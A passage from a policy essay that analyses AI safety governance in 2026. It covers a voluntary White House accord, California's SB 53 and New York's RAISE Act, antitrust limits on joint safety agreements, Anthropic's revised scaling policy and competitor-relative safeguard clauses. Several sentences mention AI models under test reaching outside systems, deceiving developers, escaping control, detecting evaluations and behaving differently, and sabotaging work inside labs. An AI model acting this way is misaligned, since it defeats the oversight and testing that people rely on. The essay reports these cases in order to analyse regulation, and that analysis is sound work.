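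A pledge can win signatures this quickly because it requires little. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Outside experts disagreed about the accord's worth. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, while Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard internet research centre, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

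### The dates agreed on 3 December

The government then created the Super Intelligence Force to follow up the accord. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that its leaders would include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has a working group on the accord and plans a system through which developers would warn the government of hacks and other incidents. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

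The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| A safety team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
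| Minimum internal standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The January standards appear to be each company's own. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" but gives no minimum that applies to all six companies. The companies may agree on shared standards at their regular meetings, but nobody has set a date for doing so. The accord therefore has a common date but no settled standard, whereas Britain's switch to decimal currency on 15 February 1971 had both a date and a fixed standard of 100 pence to the pound.

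The auditor's task is also narrow, because the accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose one company intends its filter to stop 90 per cent of requests for help with a dangerous virus, and another aims for 99 per cent. If auditors find that the filters stop 92 and 97 per cent respectively, the first company passes and the second fails, even though the first company's filter lets through nearly three times as many requests. The December statement says that the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves, but it doesn't say which tests to run.

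The auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee is due to meet, and the standards the auditor is supposed to check might take effect on the day of the meeting. The first review can establish that a company has a team, an auditor and some written standards, but it can hardly establish that they work.

### What happens if a company is late

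PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) states the main objection in its title. The published terms attach no penalty to a missed date, so a company that hires its auditor in February faces little more than embarrassment. Ostrovsky and Schwarz expect everyone in this situation to plan to finish slightly late. Outsiders might not notice the delay, because the roadmap is the only item on the list that companies have promised to announce.

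The task force has warned developers that it will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and no company wants a quarrel with the White House. But the administration has also said it will not restrict AI development. Unlike the voluntary American metric policy of 1975, the accord at least sets dates, and the government says it wants the parties to act.

The accord may also help companies prepare for a later law. A company that has hired an auditor and set up a board committee can adapt more quickly than one starting from nothing. Australia's voluntary metric committees had done most of the planning by the time the states made the last shops switch. For the accord to help in the same way, Congress or the states would have to add a legal requirement, and companies would need to see what they were preparing for. The government's separate, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier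 models was not public on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. The Act protects employees who report dangers.

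New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then rewrote it to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

| | White House accord | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Six signatories | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies |
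| Safety framework | No duty to publish | Published | Published |
| Serious incidents | Reporting system planned | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside auditor | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Starts | 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

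The state laws bind companies whether or not they signed anything, so Microsoft and Amazon are covered if they have trained a large enough model. The laws don't specify which tests a developer must run or which results are too dangerous. But SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company could therefore give the accord some legal force by writing its auditor and its minimum standards into that framework, because breaking those commitments would then violate California law. The same rule also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

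The fines are small for companies of this size. If skipping a promised test lets a company release a model two weeks early, and each day is worth $5 million, the company gains $70 million, against a fine of $1 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fine. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about €1.1 billion for a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion.

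Both laws may also miss incidents that worry people now. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached outside systems, as Mascellino recounts. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The companies probably did not have to report most of the disclosed break-ins under that definition. The federal reporting system could fill the gap, and SB 53 lets the state accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

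The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is becoming outdated too. Jared Kaplan disclosed in a December post on measuring capabilities that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under SB 53, but the company has to publish a risk summary before release only for models above it. Publishing one may therefore have been voluntary for some of the strongest models of 2026. Kaplan may not count operations exactly as the Act does, since the Act includes later fine-tuning. California's technology department has to recommend each year whether to change these definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

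### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a law that would replace state laws that conflict with federal policy. The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework, but Congress had not enacted it by the start of July 2026.

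Neither a presidential order nor a voluntary accord can repeal a state's statute, though an order can start lawsuits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation at the federal level. Until a court or Congress intervenes, developers have to obey the state laws as well.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers sell one product nationwide and should not have to satisfy fifty sets of rules. That is a fair concern about the future, but a weak objection to these two laws, because New York copied so much from California. A company that discovers a serious incident on Monday 1 March 2027 would have to tell New York by Thursday and California by 16 March, so it could meet both deadlines by sending two similar reports on Thursday. A federal law with the same duties would simplify this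 slightly. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, the main safety commitment left would be the accord, which carries no fine for ignoring it.

### Antitrust law and safety agreements

Developers could try to fill the gaps themselves by agreeing on common tests and limits. In the United States, they would have to consider the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements on prices or output almost automatically and weigh most others case by case.

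An agreement to publish testing methods would probably be safe under antitrust law, because each company could still decide what to sell and when. An agreement not to release any model until it passes a common test is riskier, since it can keep a product off the market. An agreement among rivals not to train larger models for six months looks much like a restriction on output, whatever their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

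On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Eleven days after the lawsuit, all four defendants signed an accord promising to meet regularly and write standards together.

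The subscribers may struggle to win, because American courts require evidence of an agreement, not just similar public statements. But private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, which is enough to make company lawyers wary of any meeting about when to release a model.

The White House's support does not remove the antitrust danger. In a 1940 case against the oil company Socony-Vacuum, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials gave the companies involved no immunity. The Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, seems unlikely to sue over meetings that the accord calls for, because its chairman is now on the task force. But it cannot stop customers from suing. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would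 help with harmless cases, such as shared testing methods. To agree to delay releases, developers would need a broader exemption from Congress than the one passed in 1998, which let competitors exchange information about the Year 2000 problem but did not cover agreements to hold back products.

A law requiring every developer to run a test avoids most of the antitrust risk, because developers can comply without making a deal with their rivals. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. It is therefore safer under antitrust rules for developers to ask Congress for a binding standard than to adopt one by private agreement.

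### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei made such a request in November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government would have the power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. He opposed a general pause.

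The waiting period is the most unusual of these. A company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it to develop the next one until some time between 30 April and 30 May. Evaluators would have that time to look for problems before the model influenced its successor. SecureBio, by comparison, had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes a regulator that serves the companies it oversees, for example by imposing rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Sacks had welcomed the accord in September, saying companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, so he objected to requiring audits rather than to audits themselves.

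This concern is serious because Anthropic would help to shape the rules and already has the staff to comply with them. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. A federal law could exempt smaller companies by copying the states' revenue threshold. Power to block training is harder to make safe, because officials could use it to protect a company they favoured or punish one they disliked.

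The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on what "much stronger" means. If a new model is compared with the best model anyone has built, only the leading company has to wait, and its rivals can catch up. If it is compared with the same company's previous model, every company has to wait, and the leader keeps its lead. Sacks would have a better case against the second version.

A company's support for regulation doesn't by itself show that the regulation is a trick. British retailers asked ministers for compulsory metric dates because they expected to lose customers to shops that kept using imperial units. They would have had to buy new scales like everyone else.

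## Which of these conditions hold among AI developers

AI developers fully meet none of the eight conditions. They come closer to meeting them for rules on testing and reporting than for rules on which safeguards a model needs or when a company must withhold it, so the table has separate ratings for the two kinds of rules.

| Condition | Testing and reporting | Safeguards and release limits |
|---|---|---|
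| Settled standard | Partly met: auditors can certify a company's procedures, and drafts cover evaluation and reporting | Unmet: each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Firm decision | Partly met: the EU, California and New York have passed laws, but Washington relies on a voluntary accord | Unmet: no government has decided which limits all models must meet |
| Common date | Partly met: the accord, the EU and the states each have their own dates | Unmet: there is nothing yet to attach a date to |
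| Cut-off | Partly met: regulators can fine companies that fail to publish or report | Partly met: the EU can order a model off its market, but only case by case |
| Coordinating body | Partly met: several bodies each plan a part of the work | Unmet: companies have only proposed a joint body |
| Costs covered | Partly met: the work is cheap for large companies, and laws impose it on rivals together | Unmet: a developer that delays a release can lose sales to those that don't |
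| Checkable finish | Partly met: anyone can read a published report, but few can verify it | Partly met: some outside testers get access, on the developer's terms |
| Authority | Partly met: each government can bind companies that do business in its territory | Partly met: the same is true, but one foreign holdout does more damage |

Thresholds and safeguards are still changing quickly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May. Some of the revisions may have been small, but a rival following the same rules would have had to check them four times in about three months. In version 3.0, Anthropic said it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

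Legal duties have already affected what developers publish. OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Outsiders can compare documents like this, although the comparison can only establish what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other industries.

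It is also unclear who should coordinate the work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race. Developers will have to help write the tests because they know the most about them, but they should not also decide who passes.

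### A small industry with little to replace

Perhaps one or two dozen companies would have to adopt a common AI standard, whereas metrication required every shop in a country to change units. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Practices can spread quickly in such a small group. Anthropic (2026) recalled that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own first version in 2023.

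Developers also have few physical appliances to replace. A company that runs its model in data centres can add a filter for every customer at once, without visiting anyone's home as Ontario's crews did. The work is still considerable. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) what it took to make the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons hard to evade. Staff had to keep the filters running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partners offering the model used the same protection. Anthropic nevertheless introduced these safeguards by itself in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost.

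Large customers could press for more, as Visa and General Motors did before 2000. KPMG, one of the biggest audit firms, is making Anthropic's Claude available to more than 276,000 employees, and a buyer of that size can ask for test results before it signs. But it will ask mainly about risks to itself, such as leaks of client data, and it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that keep a stranger from making a biological weapon.

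Insurers would care about harm to strangers if developers had to compensate the victims, so their influence depends on liability law. Auditors are in a stronger position because six companies have promised to hire them, though they still need a common standard to audit against. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so it must disclose material risks to investors. American companies had the same duty before 2000, and many said little about their readiness for the date change until the regulator acted.

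### Coordination or free riding

Adopting a common reporting format looks like a coordination problem. Developers can use the format at little expense and without losing customers, and each report becomes more useful as more companies use the same headings. Shared tests are similar, since a score is more useful when readers can compare it with others. A developer that expects to do badly has a reason not to take part, but people would notice its absence once its rivals had published their scores. A believable date and some visible progress might be enough to get developers to adopt both.

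Costly safeguards and delayed releases look more like a free-rider problem. A developer that holds a model back for two months may lose customers to its rivals, while everyone benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe.

Security against theft is a slightly different case. Google DeepMind (2025) called it a "collective-action problem" because one company's protection has much less social value if the others do not match it. Thieves can target whichever company is least secure. Suppose a security measure costs each of six developers $100 million a year and protects the public only when all six have it. Once five have paid, the sixth determines whether the public is protected. It will pay only if that protection is worth more than $100 million a year to the company itself, which it may not be if most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside it.

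Karnofsky does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He also rejects the "prisoner's dilemma", the two-party version of the free-rider game, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. But a free rider would also see a pause as an opportunity, so his reason does not show that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model.

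The model would be wrong if those companies would also rather race than accept a pause that bound everyone. That is plausible for a company in fifth place, since a general pause might keep it there. Such a company would oppose a mandate, whereas the British retailers who could not go metric alone asked for one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers have allowed for this problem in their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to judging a model's risk relative to competitors' models. The six frameworks are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

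OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm the facts, announce the change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also remain more protective than the rival. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable.

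A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a strict filter annoys customers and protects few people if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But to rely on this argument, a developer has to know that the rival's model is equally dangerous and less protected, and companies struggle to measure even their own models.

Williams and colleagues add that an attacker may not know about the weaker model, or may do more damage by using two models together. Other risks grow with each careless release, whatever rivals do. For example, bad medical advice reaches more people when more chatbots give it. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the risk.

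The clauses also tie each company's safeguards to the weakest in the industry. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 80 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 81 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent this.

Small concessions can also compound. If ten successive decisions each raise the total risk by 5 per cent, together they raise it by 63 per cent.

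Matching a rival's behavior can encourage cooperation when it hurts the rival. But when OpenAI weakens its filters to match a rival's, most of the harm falls on the public. A rival that does not care about misuse loses little, so the threat of matching gives it little reason to improve its own filters.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training or release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. An escape clause let it relax those safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause, though Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

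Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons, unable to make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. Laboratory trials did not resolve this, partly because they took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Second, it thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The research institute RAND had described its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

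An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Another reason, according to Karnofsky, was that the commitment had put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Staff had a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold if finding that it had would force Anthropic to stop. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

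Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Before this change, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

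In one of its new promises, Anthropic says it will match its competitors' protections, delaying its own models if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have highly capable models can contain the risk of catastrophe. This condition is hard to meet. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting it, the chance that all five would do so is 59 per cent. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could end up waiting for the others to go first. They could avoid this by agreeing to move together, but American antitrust law makes agreements about releases risky.

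In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that he preferred changing the promise openly to breaking it quietly later. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made future coordination harder among companies and with governments. He quoted an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" but still thought the company should be held accountable for abandoning it.

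Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They welcomed its new public risk reports, due every three to six months. They worried most that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also thought that a company that blamed a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

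Amodei has since campaigned more openly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow improvements to their models. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay shows that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, to its own disadvantage, but it may not achieve much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland et al., 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

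The episode supports the free-rider explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic said in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether the company would have kept it.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

No single government can bind every frontier developer. China has large AI companies and is writing its own standards. In August 2026 an official said the country had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported that China has also led work on 78 international AI standards.

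These totals give little information about the most dangerous models. Of the 78 international standards, 49 concern particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the other 29 cover general subjects, including data governance and security. China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, but the examples Xinhua gives are deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, not weapons or loss of control.

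In November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced a plan for safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, found no timetable or completed rules. China may therefore bind its own developers before the United States binds American ones, but nobody can yet tell whether the two countries would require the same tests.

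Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much this matters. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

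Their disagreement depends partly on how long the safety work will take. An American rule could be enough if the work takes six months and developers have a nine-month lead, but if it takes four years, the rule would use up the lead before the work was done.

Governments have some influence over foreign companies that want access to their markets. A Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has to follow the AI Act, much as other networks adopted the ARPANET's new protocol to reach it. But the EU cannot control what the same company does in China.

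Open-weight models are even harder to control. A developer releases one by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy and alter it to remove safeguards. The developer cannot recall these copies, and no regulator can switch them off.

Unlike Australia's old imperial scales, software does not wear out, although a model released in 2026 will probably look weak beside those of 2029. A standard could still apply before a developer publishes a model's weights, while the developer controls every copy. Once a model with dangerous abilities is public, the rest of society has to defend against it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

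### How far the Year 2000 comparison goes

The LessWrong post *Y2K* presents the Year 2000 problem as a disaster that people saw coming and prevented. Its author, who works on programming tools and software maintenance, follows Martyn Thomas in crediting the repairs to early failures, tests and pressure from auditors and Visa. He or she hopes that preventing dangerous AI will turn out more like Y2K than like the response to Covid-19.

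The post and its replies mostly compare Y2K with the pandemic, but the same differences are relevant to AI. Once a bank had repaired a program, the date fault did not change into a new form and break it again. By contrast, people who want to get around an AI model's filters keep looking for new methods, and each new model can do things that the last one could not.

Y2K also had a deadline that nobody could move. *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026), a personal blog post, contrasts this with AI and adds that programmers knew how to fix the Y2K problem by finding the date fields, expanding them and testing the result. Nobody has an equally reliable method for making an advanced AI model safe.

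Rehearsals also took few resources, and one reader of the LessWrong post thought this must have been the decisive advantage. AI evaluations are also rehearsals, but a model, unlike Chrysler's door locks, may detect a test and behave differently. Another reader pointed out that companies had about three years for a one-time repair, so they could budget for it. An AI safety standard, by contrast, would require more work for each new model.

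Y2K is a better precedent for the reporting rules than for the safeguards. Developers know how to fill in a common form, a government can set a deadline, and an auditor can check the result fairly cheaply. Developers have less reason to pay for safeguards than banks had to repair their software, because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection with the developer.

### What the old remedies would look like

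A legal cut-off for AI might bar developers from offering a new frontier model after a certain date unless an approved tester had found its safeguards adequate. The penalty would have to exceed what a company could earn by releasing early. The rule should also cover powerful models that companies use only internally, because Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by AI to arise first inside the companies that build it. The main weakness of a cut-off is that nobody has agreed on what counts as passing. A government that set the date now might have to move it, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

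Purchasing rules would be easier to introduce. Governments could buy AI only from developers that report their evaluations in a common format and give outside testers access. Similar rules worked for metric construction, where the state was a large customer, but did much less to spread metric units to other goods or to increase the use of IPv6.

The state's limited buying power is the weakness here too. Suppose a developer has sales of $50 billion a year, of which $1.5 billion (3 per cent) are to governments. If a one-month delay cost it half a month's sales, it would lose about $2.1 billion, more than its government sales for the whole year. Government purchasing could therefore give the developer enough reason to produce better reports, but not to accept long delays.

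Liability would make developers pay for harm that reasonable safeguards could have prevented. It could also weaken the excuse that a rival was just as careless. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy with a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable, even though no mine could have prevented the illness alone. A developer that recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards against it would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

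Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, it would be worth spending up to $10 billion to remove that risk. But a company with $1 trillion in assets can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so liability alone gives it reason to spend only up to $1 billion.

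Congress could also protect information sharing, as it did for Year 2000 readiness in 1998. Developers could then exchange test methods and reports of failed safeguards with less fear of lawsuits or antitrust claims. This would help with shared tests and let companies know more about one another's safeguards, but it would not make anyone pay for stronger ones. It could also help a developer confirm that a rival's safeguards were weaker, which is the first step towards lowering its own under a clause like OpenAI's.

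The last remedy is to tie the date to a finished standard, as the European Commission first proposed for its high-risk rules. Developers would never have to build to a draft, but companies on the drafting committee could gain by working slowly, as they could have in Europe. The law would therefore need a final date that applied even if the standard was unfinished, and a government body ready to issue a simpler list of tests if the committee missed that date.
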